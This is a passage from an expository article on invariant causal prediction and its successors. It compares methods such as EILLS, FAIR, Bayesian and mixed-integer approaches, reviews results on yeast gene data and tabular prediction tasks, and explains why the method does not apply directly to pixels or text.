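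But this result is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it rules out a fast method that both keeps ICP's limit on false causes and finds a stable set whenever there is one. A fast method can keep the limit alone, for example by always returning an empty list. The result doesn't show that any particular table with 30 or 300 columns is hard to search. The covariances above come from a logic puzzle, not from data on schools or cells, and programs solve many large 3SAT instances that come up in practice, even though 3SAT is NP-hard. Some tables are easy to search. For example, if the true causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, we can examine the predictors one at a time. Causal Dantzig avoids the problem by assuming more about how the environments differ.

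### Penalties for instability

Several newer methods replace the tests with a single quantity to minimise. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) introduced an estimator called EILLS, which chooses the weights β that minimise

average squared error + γ × (sum over selected predictors j of the average over environments e of (E_e[X_j(Y − Xβ)])²)

The selected predictors are those with nonzero weights, and E_e is the average in environment e. In an ordinary regression, the average of X_j times the error is zero for every predictor used. The penalty is therefore zero only if the same β is the regression solution for the selected predictors in every environment. With a large γ, EILLS picks the most predictive of the stable sets, whereas ICP keeps only the predictors that all stable sets share. In one simulation in the paper, the average squared error of the weights from pooled regression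 stayed near 4 at every sample size, while for EILLS it was about 0.1 at a sample size of 200.

These results are for the true minimum, and finding it still requires going through the subsets. When Zhang and colleagues ran EILLS for comparison, they limited it to 15 preselected predictors. They also found that EILLS can select an effect of the target, because it compares only the weights across environments. For example, an effect used as the only predictor might have a weight of ½ in both environments, but a residual variance of 1 in one and 1.5 in the other. EILLS would count this set as stable. In a simulation based on this example, with ten predictors and 500 observations per environment, EILLS often selected the effect.

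Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extended the idea to curved relationships with a method called FAIR. One neural network, g, predicts the target. For each environment, a second network, f_e, searches for a pattern in the errors that g leaves behind, using only the variables that g uses. Training minimises over g, and maximises over the f_e,

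prediction loss + γ × (sum over e of E_e[(Y − g(X)) f_e(X) − ½ f_e(X)²])

If f_e can take any shape, the maximum of the second part is half the average squared difference between g and the true mean of Y given those variables in environment e. It is zero only if g equals that mean in every environment.

FAIR gives each variable a random on-off switch instead of going through the subsets. It approximates the switches with values between 0 and 1 and adjusts everything by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most neural networks. No theorem guarantees that this descent reaches the minimum. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with 11 predictors, FAIR had found none of the causes after 10,000 steps and more than 1,000 seconds.

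In their 2025 paper, Gu and colleagues propose a method that is easier to compute, invariance-guided regularization. It minimises

½ × average squared error + γ × (sum over j of w_j |β_j|)

This is a Lasso in which each predictor X_j has its own penalty, w_j. To find w_j, the method goes through every set of at most k predictors that contains X_j, measures how much the best linear prediction from that set differs between environments, and takes the smallest value. A predictor in at least one small stable set therefore has no penalty.

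The choice of k matters. In the earlier example where income and test scores both affect schooling and one country holds a tutoring lottery, income alone has the same weight in both countries, but test scores alone do not. With k = 1, the method penalises test scores, a true cause. With k = 2, it also considers the two together, finds the same weights in both countries, and penalises neither. If every cause belongs to a stable set of at most k predictors, and γ is large enough, the method recovers the correct weights with unlimited data. (It also needs every set that contains a misleading predictor to be unstable.)

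With a smaller γ, the method keeps some predictors whose relation to the target changes only a little, which can help prediction. Gu and colleagues tried this on daily stock returns with 199 predictors. Setting k = 2 reduced the number of sets to consider from about 8 × 10⁵⁹ to 19,900. They trained on two periods of 100 days and tested on four later ones. For one property company, American Tower, the squared error in the worst period was on average 13% lower than from always predicting zero. With Causal Dantzig, it was 15% higher than from always predicting zero. This is evidence of steadier prediction, but nobody knows which stocks, if any, cause American Tower's returns.

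### Bayesian versions

Wu and colleagues calculate a posterior probability for each set of predictors. They fit one model of the target to the pooled data and a separate model to each environment. The posterior probability of a set S is then proportional to

prior probability of S × product over all cases of (p_pooled(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S))

If S is stable, the two models agree and every ratio is close to 1. If S is unstable, the ratios are typically below 1, and their product shrinks quickly. For example, if the typical ratio is 0.99, the product over a thousand cases is about 0.00004.

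With p predictors, the exact calculation has to cover all 2ᵖ sets, and Wu and colleagues ran it on up to ten predictors. For larger tables they use a variational approximation, which gives each predictor its own independent probability of belonging to the stable set, so there are only p numbers to adjust. They ran this version on all 6,169 genes without preselection. In the simulations with 450 predictors, its rate of exact recovery approached 100% as the number of environments rose to 40.

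Wu and colleagues prove that the exact posterior settles on the true set as the data grow, if only one set is stable. If all sets are equally likely at the start, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as

2ᵖ × e^(−κnEμ)

where n is the number of cases per environment, E is here the number of environments, κ is a constant between 0 and 1, and μ measures how unstable the least unstable wrong set is. Each new predictor doubles the first factor, which a fixed number of extra cases could offset if μ stayed the same. But a new predictor also creates new wrong sets, and if one of them is nearly stable, μ falls.

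The Bayesian method does not limit false causes the way ICP does. A posterior probability of 0.95 depends on the prior and the model, and if several sets of variables are stable, the posterior spreads over all of them. In the simulations with ten predictors and few environments, the Bayesian method included wrong variables more often than ICP.

Madaleno and colleagues take a different Bayesian approach, which avoids subsets by fitting a single regression on all predictors. They let each weight vary between environments and report the predictors whose weights are clearly nonzero and nearly constant. They used it on 200 preselected genes. Because the method uses only the full regression, however, it can mistake an effect for a cause. In the earlier three-variable example, if only the cause X₁ shifts, the full regression has the same weights in both environments, so the method would report the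 effect X₂, which ICP would not do.

### Mixed-integer programming

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method that can search all the subsets without visiting each one. They give every set S an instability score:

I(S) = weighted average over pairs of environments of (squared difference in regression weights + ρ × squared difference in residual variance)

The number ρ sets the importance of the second part, which is what EILLS lacks. Their estimator then picks the set that minimises

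average squared error + γ × I(S) + λ × (number of predictors in S)

They write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each predictor has a switch that is 0 (off) or 1 (on). Suppose the best set found so far has a total of 5. The solver fixes two switches, say income on and test score off, and lets the others take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and that minimum is no larger than the total of any real set with those two switches fixed. If the minimum is 6, none of those sets can beat 5, so the solver can discard a quarter of all the subsets at once. The solver can also stop early and report how far the current answer could be from the best one. In the worst case it still takes exponential time, as expected from the NP-hardness result.

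Zhang and colleagues solved problems with 20 predictors exactly. For larger problems, including some with more than 50 predictors, they used a faster approximation that adds or removes one predictor at a time. They prove that the estimator finds exactly the right causes with probability at least 1 − 7/p, where p is the number of predictors, if the sample is large enough and none of the true effects is too weak. This guarantee is weak when there are few predictors, and with 20 it is only 65%.

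They also propose a test that is closer to ICP. For each predictor, it finds the lowest instability score among the sets that omit that predictor. If even that score is too high to be due to chance, no stable set omits the predictor, so it must be a cause. Li and Goeman's p-values follow the same logic, but this test requires solving p optimisation problems instead of running 2ᵖ tests. The threshold for the score is set by a bootstrap, which simulates how much the scores of stable sets vary by chance.

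This test limits the probability of reporting a false cause to α, but only as the sample grows while the number of predictors stays fixed. In simulations with ten predictors, it stayed within this limit and found more true causes than ICP. Combining the test with the quicker approximation is risky because, if the approximation misses the most stable set, the lowest score it finds is too high and the test may report a false cause.

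| Method | Most predictors in the experiments above | Limit of α on false causes |
|---|---|---|
| EILLS | 15 | no |
| FAIR | 11 | no |
| Invariance-guided regularization | 199 | no |
| Bayesian, exact | 10 | no |
| Bayesian, variational | 6,169 | no |
| Mixed-integer estimator | 20 exactly, over 50 approximately | no |
| Mixed-integer test | 13 | in large samples |

Zhang and colleagues suggest using their two procedures together on larger tables. The estimator uses one part of the data to pick a shortlist of variables, and the test then checks the shortlist on the rest. As with any preselection, the limit on false causes holds only if the shortlist contains every parent.

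## How has it performed on real tables of data?

Where researchers could check ICP's answers, most of the causes it reported were right, but it reported very few. Prediction models based on the same idea, which use only causal variables, have usually done worse in new settings than ordinary models that use every column.

### Simulated systems

Peters and colleagues simulated 100 random linear systems. ICP rarely reported a false cause, but LiNGAM was more often the best method for finding the exact set of causes. ICP was best in 23 systems and GIES, which searches over causal graphs, was best in 14. GIES was given the variables that each intervention had changed, while ICP was given only whether each case came from the undisturbed or the disturbed system.

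LiNGAM's lead is a little odd, because it relies on non-normal noise and the noise in these systems was normal. Mixing disturbed and undisturbed data makes the noise non-normal, which may have helped LiNGAM, but no theorem justifies using it this way. It would also be hard to know in advance which method to choose, because none of the simulation settings had a correlation above 0.3 with the differences in performance between methods.

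### The yeast study

Unlike most real data, the yeast data that Peters and colleagues used provide a way to check ICP's answers. They cover the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 altered strains, each lacking one gene. If ICP reports gene A as a cause of gene B, and one of the strains lacks A, we can see whether B's activity changed in that strain.

Peters and colleagues counted an effect as confirmed if B's activity in that strain fell within the lowest or highest 1% of its values in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this standard, so random guesses would be right about that often.

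To keep the answers out of the data given to ICP, the researchers divided the altered strains into three groups. When looking for the effects of gene A, they used only the two groups that did not contain the strain lacking A. These strains formed one environment, and ordinary yeast formed the other.

Running ICP on thousands of genes also took several shortcuts:

- For each target, a regression method called boosting preselected ten genes.
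- ICP tested only subsets of at most three genes, which cut the number of subsets from 1,024 to 176.
- They kept a result only if ICP named a single gene as the cause.
- They divided the level α = 0.01 by 1,479 to allow for the number of deleted genes.

ICP reported eight effects that the strains could check, and six of them were confirmed. Eight random guesses would do this well about once in 70,000 attempts, if the guesses were independent. For comparison, Peters and colleagues took the eight strongest effects according to each of several other methods. GIES got two right, and so did IDA, which estimates effects from ordinary yeast alone. Ranking pairs by correlation got one or two right. Random guessing gets two or fewer right about 95% of the time, so none of these methods clearly beat chance. (LiNGAM was too slow to run on this many genes.)

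The results depended on the settings. Peters and colleagues made a prediction for a target only if at least one set of genes had a p-value above 0.1. The table shows the results when they lowered this threshold, used the Lasso for preselection, or replaced the quick residual test with the slower Chow test.

| Invariance test | Preselection | Confirmed, threshold 0.1 | Confirmed, threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
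| Residuals | boosting | 6 of 8 | 9 of 21 |
| Residuals | Lasso | 5 of 8 | 8 of 17 |
| Chow | boosting | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| Chow | Lasso | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |

Even the lowest of these success rates, 9 of 21 (43%), is far above chance. But in that row, only three of the 13 predictions added by the lower threshold were right. When no set fits a target well, an assumption has probably failed, and it seems sensible to make no prediction.

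Two of the original eight effects failed the check, far more than expected at the 1% level. Peters and colleagues list possible reasons, including hidden variables, curved relationships, and deletions that also disturbed other genes. The check itself could also be wrong, because each strain supplies only one measurement. Even a confirmed effect may be indirect, so the six confirmations do not show that ICP found six direct causes.

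ICP found only six of the effects in this study. If 9.2% of about nine million gene pairs have an effect, there are more than 800,000 effects in total. Many of these are indirect, and the shortcuts removed others from consideration, but the list is still too incomplete to describe how yeast genes affect one another.

Wu and colleagues repeated the study with 262 samples of ordinary yeast. Among the methods they compared, ICP had the second-highest share of correct predictions but found the smallest share of the true effects. It made 67 correct predictions, compared with 371 for their own Bayesian method, which had the highest share correct. Reporting every gene correlated with the target found 87% of the true effects, but only 11% of the predictions that could be checked were correct.

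Wu and colleagues also looked at ten targets from a 2016 analysis by Meinshausen and others, who had run ICP on 50 resampled versions of the data and kept the most stable findings. Nine of those ten findings pass the check. One is the effect of YPL273W on YMR321C, the gene pair used earlier as an example of stability. When they ran ICP without the resampling, it found six of the nine and returned nothing for the other three.

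Some of these confirmations may be weaker evidence than they seem. Yeast gene names give positions on the chromosome, and four of the nine pairs, such as YMR103C and YMR104C, are neighbours or nearly so. Deleting a gene can disturb the DNA next to it, so the effect could come from that disturbance rather than from one gene normally regulating the other.

### The school study

In the study of American pupils, the true causes are unknown, so the method's results can't be checked against them. When the pupils were split by distance from a four-year college, 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of the 13 attributes passed the stability test. The empty set failed because pupils who lived near a college earned degrees at a different rate from those who lived farther away.

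Two variables had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. A higher test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a college degree made it less likely. Since a variable gets a weight of zero in any set that omits it, both must be in all 1,565 passing sets. Only 2,048 sets contain both, so about three-quarters of those passed. Once a set contained these two variables, the others in it hardly affected whether it passed, so the data provide little information about the other 11.

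Madaleno and colleagues reanalysed the same pupils with the same split. Their Bayesian method also picked out the test score and, less clearly, the father's education, and it added low family income as a third cause. This is plausible, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both analyses rely on the same debatable assumption about distance from a college. Peters and colleagues offered the study only as an example of how to use ICP.

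### What the theory promises for prediction

The case for using causes to predict in new settings rests on a theorem about the worst case. The linear version is short enough to prove here. Suppose Y = Xγ + ε, where the causal weights γ are zero for variables that are not direct causes, and ε has mean zero. Now somebody sets all the predictors by hand, to values a. This doesn't affect ε, so a predictor with weights b has an average squared error of

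E[(Y − ab)²] = Var(ε) + (a(γ − b))²

The second term is always zero if b = γ, but for any other b, some choice of a makes it as large as we like. The causal weights therefore have the smallest worst-case error.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the general version of the theorem, which needs two premises. All of the target's parents must be among the features, and the new domain (their word for an environment) must differ from the old ones only through do-interventions on the features. The theorem then gives an upper bound on the causal predictor's error in the new domain. Another predictor may still do better there, and often will if the change is mild.

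The three-variable system from earlier shows how large the change has to be. X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and all the noise has variance 1 in the training environment. The best predictor there is 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂. Suppose a new environment changes only the variance of ε₂, the noise in X₂, to v. The prediction error is then

Y − 0.5·X₁ − 0.5·X₂ = 0.5·ε_Y − 0.5·ε₂

and its average square is 0.25 + 0.25v. The causal predictor, which is just X₁, has an error of 1 whatever v is. It wins only if v is greater than 3.

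| v | X₁ alone | 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ | Both, with new weights fitted in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.90 |

So leaving the effect out helps only once the noise in it has more than tripled. The last column shows that even then, X₂ remains useful if we have enough labelled data from the new environment to fit new weights.

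The kind of change matters as well as its size. Fixing X₂ at a value a removes the link between Y and X₂. With X₁ still at variance 1, the second predictor's error becomes 1.25 + 0.25a², which is larger than the causal predictor's error for every a. The theorem is about interventions like this. But moving from one state to another rarely cuts the link between, say, schooling and salary, and is more likely to weaken it a little.

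Nastl and Hardt ran simulations in which they shifted the target, its causes, its effects or the hidden confounders by varying amounts. Using all features gave the best predictions in the new domain, except when only the target's effects shifted and the shift was strong. In that case, the causal features did best.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Their main study used real data for 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes or receives food stamps. Each table came divided into domains, and they trained models in some domains and tested them in another.

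Nobody knows the true causes in these tables, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The wider "arguably causal" group adds features whose influence on the target is only plausible or may run both ways. For diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body weight is only arguably causal, because it affects the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. They classed high blood pressure and past strokes as "anti-causal", meaning effects of diabetes.

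| Task | What separates the domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | region of the US | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Unemployment | level of education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Diabetes | race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Public health insurance | disability | 19 | 16 | 8 |

The main comparison included 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the training domains and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

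The lower accuracy of causal features did not generally come with a smaller drop in a new domain. In seven tasks, the drop was clearly larger with causal features than with all features. It was smaller only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave everybody the same answer.

Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt considered anti-causal, meaning effects of the target. Adding them to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This is surprising because the anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

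These findings do not seem to depend on a few mistakes in sorting features into causal groups. Nastl and Hardt moved single features in and out of the groups, and in 14 tasks they tried 500 random subsets of the features. Subsets clearly beat the full set only in a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly, and all of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, but removing it may have helped because the mix of skills differed a lot between the training and test schools.

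### How ICP and IRM did on the same tasks

Six tasks met ICP's requirements of at least two large training domains and a moderate number of features. ICP reported causes in only one, predicting unemployment. Models trained on those causes did about as well as models trained on the hand-picked causal features, but worse than models trained on the arguably causal ones.

Sample size may be part of the reason. ICP ran on 121,154 people for income and 158,015 for unemployment. With so many people, a test can detect very small differences between domains, and probably no set of survey questions predicts income in exactly the same way in every region of the US. If every set fails the test, ICP returns nothing.

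That may still be better than a wrong answer. The PC algorithm, an older method that infers causal graphs from conditional independences, reported causes in four of 14 tasks. In the unemployment task, one reported cause was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is surely a result of being unemployed.

Nastl and Hardt also tested five machine learning methods motivated by causality on eight tasks. One was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns its own features and looks for ones whose relation to the target is stable. None of the five beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, though they were typically more accurate than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

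### Where the theorem's premises fail

None of this contradicts the theorem, as Nastl and Hardt say. They doubt, with good reason, that its premises hold in tables like these.

The causal groups are almost certainly incomplete. In the two tasks based on intensive-care records, they contain five of 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt deliberately left out doubtful features and accepted that this might exclude real causes. The arguably causal groups are more likely to contain all the recorded parents, but they probably contain some effects too. Neither group is the set that the theorem is about, and both leave out any causes that nobody recorded.

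The target's mechanism also changes between domains. American states have different rules about who can receive food stamps, so identical households in two states may get different answers. Some tasks define their domains by a likely cause of the target. The high blood pressure task, for example, separates domains by body mass index, and being overweight raises blood pressure directly. This breaks ICP's assumption that the environment affects the target only through the predictors. These tasks are therefore a poor test of whether ICP works when its assumptions hold, but a better test of what to expect when someone takes an ordinary survey and hopes that causal features will make a model more reliable.

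A small change to the three-variable example shows why including effects of Y helps predict it when the mechanism changes. Suppose a new environment raises every Y by c, because of a new rule or a shift in a hidden cause. X₁ does not change, so the error of the causal predictor, which uses only X₁, rises from 1 to 1 + c². But X₂ is an effect of Y and also rises by c, so the predictor that uses both variables has an error of 0.5 + 0.25c². With c = 2, the errors are 5 and 1.5.

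Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer this kind of explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results, arguing that the environments differ mainly in hidden confounders. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X inside every environment, but a hidden confounder has a different average in each. A regression on the pooled data showed Y falling as X rises, and so did IRM and two other methods designed for new environments. Giving the model summaries of X in each environment, such as its average, recovered the right direction. Adding a column related to the hidden confounder improved the predictions further.

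On this view, non-causal columns help because they stand in for causes missing from the table. The food stamp data offer a plausible example. Nastl and Hardt found that accuracy in the new region fell when they removed a column on how each person is related to the head of the household. Living with grandparents or roommates probably doesn't make somebody eligible, but it may provide a lot of information about household needs that the survey doesn't measure. Reddy and colleagues report evidence that hidden confounding is common in such tables, though the evidence is indirect because nobody has measured the confounders.

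Another reason is that the shifts are mild. Nastl and Hardt point out that if domains differ only in how common each combination of features is (covariate shift), the best predictor from all features is the same in every domain, so dropping a useful column gains nothing.

### Newer tests

Later results are more mixed, but none shows a clear advantage for using causes alone. The 2025 paper *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* trained models on intensive-care patients aged 75 or under and tested them on older ones. One model used only variables selected by a causal discovery step, and it predicted well for the older patients. A version that also used the remaining variables did even better and beat the competing methods in most cases.

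*CAFE* (2026) tests a system that builds new features by combining existing columns, using an estimated causal graph to guide which ones it combines. Under artificial shifts that left the target's mechanism unchanged, its accuracy fell only about a third to a quarter as much as that of systems guided by correlation. It also did well on American census data, the source of several of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. It kept between 91% and 95% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, one correlation-guided system did worse than using the raw columns. These results are more favorable to causal methods, but the system uses the causal graph only to guide its choice of features, so they don't show that a model should discard everything that isn't a cause.

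Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why stable predictors tend to do worse than ordinarily trained ones. The available environments usually do not determine which set of features is stable, and even a stable set may predict poorly in the target environment, where the predictor will be used. They then ask whether a few labelled cases from the target environment would help.

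Their example is predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. Suppose we know that the new population has a different range of skin tones, which alters one symptom, but we don't know whether the other symptom is affected. The two candidate sets are then the causes alone and the causes plus the other symptom. We can train a model on each set with the plentiful old data and use the new cases to choose between the models.

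For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that this works if the candidates' errors in the new population differ by more than roughly

log(number of candidates) / (number of new labelled cases)

and that if the difference is smaller, no method can reliably get the benefit of the better candidate. (The old data must also be plentiful, and the predictors must not have shifted too far.) With four times as many new cases, a difference a quarter as large is enough. Simply comparing the candidates' average errors on the new cases can be much less efficient. In general, four times as many cases then only halve the difference we can detect.

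Causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large, because large shifts tend to create large differences between the candidate predictors. In the three-variable example, the two predictors' errors are 1 and 3 when v is 11, and a handful of labelled cases should be enough to choose between them. When v is 3.1, the errors are 1 and 1.025. Telling the predictors apart would then take many more cases, but a wrong choice would add only 0.025 to the error.

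### Keeping some of the effects

A model built for prediction can keep an effect of the target if the relation between the two is stable. When only X₁ shifts in the three-variable example, using X₂ as well halves the error. ICP leaves X₂ out, which is right for finding causes but discards information that would improve prediction. The invariance-guided regularization of Gu and colleagues allows a compromise. With its penalty at zero it is ordinary regression, and as the penalty grows it moves gradually towards the causal solution.

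These methods still assume that some set of features predicts the target in the same way in every environment. Goddard and Xiang (2026) drop this assumption in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. They allow the target's mechanism to change, as long as at least one effect of the target responds to the target in the same way across environments.

Suppose the target is whether a pupil earns a degree. Among people who scored 60 on the test, those with a degree earn 50,000 a year on average and those without earn 30,000, and this is the same in every country. In a new country, the chance of a degree at a given score is different, and nobody has recorded who has one. We do have scores and salaries, and people who scored 60 earn 44,000 on average. If p is the share of them with a degree, then

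44,000 = p × 50,000 + (1 − p) × 30,000

which gives p = 0.7. The two salary averages come from the old countries and the overall average comes from the new one, so the method needs no degree records from the new country. ICP would fail here, because the distribution of the target given its causes has changed.

Goddard and Xiang call this environment-label separation. They write the probability of each label as the same function, in every environment, of a quantity that may change but that we can estimate without labels. In the example, that quantity is the average salary at each test score. With three possible labels instead of two, the same calculation needs a second stable effect.

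The two groups must also differ clearly. An error of 1,000 in the overall average would change p by 0.5 if graduates earned only 2,000 more than other people, but by 0.05 if they earned 20,000 more. The user must then find a stable effect. Their algorithm searches for one by penalising relations that differ between the training environments, but this cannot guarantee that the relation will hold in the new environment.

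Researchers tested the method on simulated data and on a light tunnel, an optical apparatus whose known parts they can intervene on. It consistently beat standard methods and earlier methods based on invariance, including when the interventions changed the target's own mechanism. A light tunnel is a favourable case, since its sensors obey the same physical laws in every experiment. The extra pay that comes with a degree varies a lot between countries, so the salary example would probably work less neatly on real data.

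## Why can the method not be run directly on pixels or words?

ICP looks for causes among the columns of a table. If each photograph were a row with a column for every pixel, or each sentence a row with a column for every word position, there would be a huge number of subsets to test. The columns would also not mean the same thing from row to row, and the real causes would be mixed together in them. The label might be a cause of the picture instead of an effect of it, and the picture might leave out something relevant.

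### A position is not a variable

In the school data, the test score column contains a test score for every pupil, but a pixel near the middle of a photograph might show a cow's flank in one picture and grass in the next, just because the cow has moved.

Suppose a photograph is a strip of four pixels, each dark (D) or light (L). A cow appears as two dark pixels side by side, and a camel as two dark pixels with a light one between them. The animal can stand anywhere in the strip:

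- cow: DDLL, LDDL or LLDD
- camel: DLDL or LDLD

What separates the species is the gap, and no pixel is the gap. Pixels 1 and 3 together reveal the species, because they differ for a cow and match for a camel. The same is true of pixels 2 and 4. Both pairs therefore pass the invariance test, wherever the animals stand at each site. But the pairs have no pixel in common, so ICP reports nothing. Real photographs contain far more of this redundancy. (The problem is smaller when every picture has the same layout, as passport photographs do.)

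Words have the same problem. The fourth word is "not" in both "The film was not good" and "Good film and not long", although the first is a complaint and the second is praise. In "I did not enjoy the film", which means much the same as the first sentence, the fourth word is "enjoy". *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that different blocks of text can carry the same topic or sentiment. It proposes a rule that reduces each document to a few measures, such as whether a candidate's biography mentions a career as a lawyer. ICP could use those measures as columns, but somebody has to supply the rule.

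Pixels also do not cause the things a picture shows. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) compares them to the atoms of a table, which make up the table but do not cause it. It should be possible to change a cause and its effect separately, at least to some extent, but nobody can add a hump to a picture without changing its pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues call a causal graph over pixels an "awkward assumption" and think it is more reasonable to look for causation between the real things in front of the camera.

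### The causes are mixed together

We can write the picture as

X = g(Z)

where Z is a list of hidden quantities, such as the animal's shape, the background and the light, and g is the process that turns them into pixels. Researchers call g the mixing function. The candidate causes are now in Z, but the table contains only X.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain why this defeats ICP. If every column of X depends on both a cause and an effect of the target, no subset of the columns contains the cause alone. The three-variable example shows this with numbers. Again Y = Z₁ + ε_Y and Z₂ = Y + ε₂, and the variances of Z₁ and ε₂ rise from 1 to 4 in the second environment. When the table contained the cause and the effect as separate columns, ICP correctly reported the cause. Suppose it contains only these two mixtures:

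- A = Z₁ + Z₂
- B = Z₁ − Z₂

| Set | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set (variance of Y) | 2 | 5 | fails |
| {A} (weight) | 0.5 | 0.43 | fails |
| {B} (weight) | −0.5 | −0.2 | fails |
| {A, B} (weights) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.3 | fails |

Every set fails, so ICP returns nothing. The combination (A + B)/2 equals Z₁ and would pass with a weight of 1 in both environments, but ICP doesn't test it because it can only keep or drop whole columns. Even this simple case has infinitely many possible combinations, and a camera mixes its inputs in a much more complicated way than adding and subtracting.

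Lu and colleagues also mention that ICP found no causes in one of their simulations, even with unmixed variables. This result is weak evidence about mixing because only the noise in the effect changed between the training environments, which makes the empty set stable.

### When the label causes the picture

ICP assumes that the target's causes are among the predictors. In image classification, the target may instead be a cause of the predictors, which are pixels. An animal's species affects its shape, and therefore the pixels in its photograph, but the pixels have no effect on the species. Machine learning researchers call such a task anti-causal.

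Suppose we run ICP on two features that somebody has already extracted from the pictures, whether a hump is visible and whether the background is grass. The animals at each site are half cows and half camels. A hump is visible in 90% of the camel pictures, and something that looks like one, such as a bush, appears in 10% of the cow pictures. As in the earlier example, 95% of each species are on their usual background at the first site and 70% at the second. Within each species, the hump and the background are independent.

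The first column of results in the table below is for this case. In the second column, 80% of the animals at the second site are cows. In the third column, the animals are the same as in the second column, but the label comes from an annotator who sees only the pictures and looks for a hump. The annotator writes "cow" on 98% of the pictures without a hump and on 2% of those with one. Each cell gives the probability of the label "cow" at the first site and then at the second.

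| What we know about the picture | Label is the species, same mix | Label is the species, mix changes | Label is from an annotator, mix changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (empty set) | 0.50, 0.50: passes | 0.50, 0.80: fails | 0.50, 0.73: fails |
| No hump | 0.90, 0.90: passes | 0.90, 0.97: fails | 0.98, 0.98: passes |
| Grass | 0.95, 0.70: fails | 0.95, 0.90: fails | 0.85, 0.81: fails |
| No hump, on grass | 0.994, 0.955: fails | 0.994, 0.988: fails | 0.98, 0.98: passes |
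| ICP reports | nothing | nothing | hump |

In the first case, ICP correctly reports nothing, because nothing in the picture causes the species. But a classifier that relies on the hump is still right 90% of the time at both sites, compared with 50% for guessing. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, therefore call a predictor based only on the label's causes "vacuous" in such problems. They consider a narrower range of changes, in which only the distribution of a hidden common cause varies, so a stable predictor can use effects of the label.

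In the second case, changing the mix of animals is an intervention on the target, so every set fails. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) points out that in general no single predictor is then optimal everywhere, though the loss is small if the mix changes only a little. In the example, the rule "no hump means cow" is still right 90% of the time, because it recognises 90% of each species. But at a site where 95% of the animals were cows, it would do worse than always answering "cow".

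In both of these cases, the distribution of the hump given the species does stay the same. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) uses this kind of stability to define "core" features, whose distribution given the label is the same everywhere, and calls the features that can change "style". In one of its experiments, a network learned to tell whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. In the training photographs, image quality was lower for people with glasses. The network was wrong on 2% of new photographs with the same difference in quality, and on 65% when quality was higher for people with glasses. ICP would not have reported the core features here, because they are effects of the label.

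In the third case, ICP works as intended because the picture comes before the annotator's label, and the mix of animals can affect that label only through the picture. Changing the mix caused the problem in the second case, but here it helps by making the empty set fail the invariance test.

Researchers disagree about which direction is more common. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, consider most machine learning tasks anti-causal. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imagined conversation between two students, one of whom takes the opposite view. The student argues that most labels are human annotations of existing pictures, and that datasets often use several annotators per picture to make the labels nearly certain.

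The direction depends on how somebody collected the labels.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that if a person classifies an existing image, the image is a cause of the label, but if people set out to photograph a given object, the label is a cause of the image. The same X-ray can get its label from a radiologist who looked at it or from a biopsy of the tumour. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) gives a similar example for text. If writers state their intent before they write, the intent causes the text, but if other people read the text and guess the intent, the text causes the label. Some datasets, such as those for machine translation, mix both causal directions.

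The causal direction also matters for methods other than ICP. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) studies models whose predictions should not change when an irrelevant part of the input changes. It finds that the right way to train such a model, and what the training guarantees in a new setting, depend on whether the label causes the features or the reverse.

### When the picture leaves something out

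In a table, ICP needs a column for every cause of the target. The equivalent requirement for pictures is that each picture X determines all the relevant hidden variables Z. This means the function g that produces X from Z must be injective, so that two different lists Z never produce the same X.

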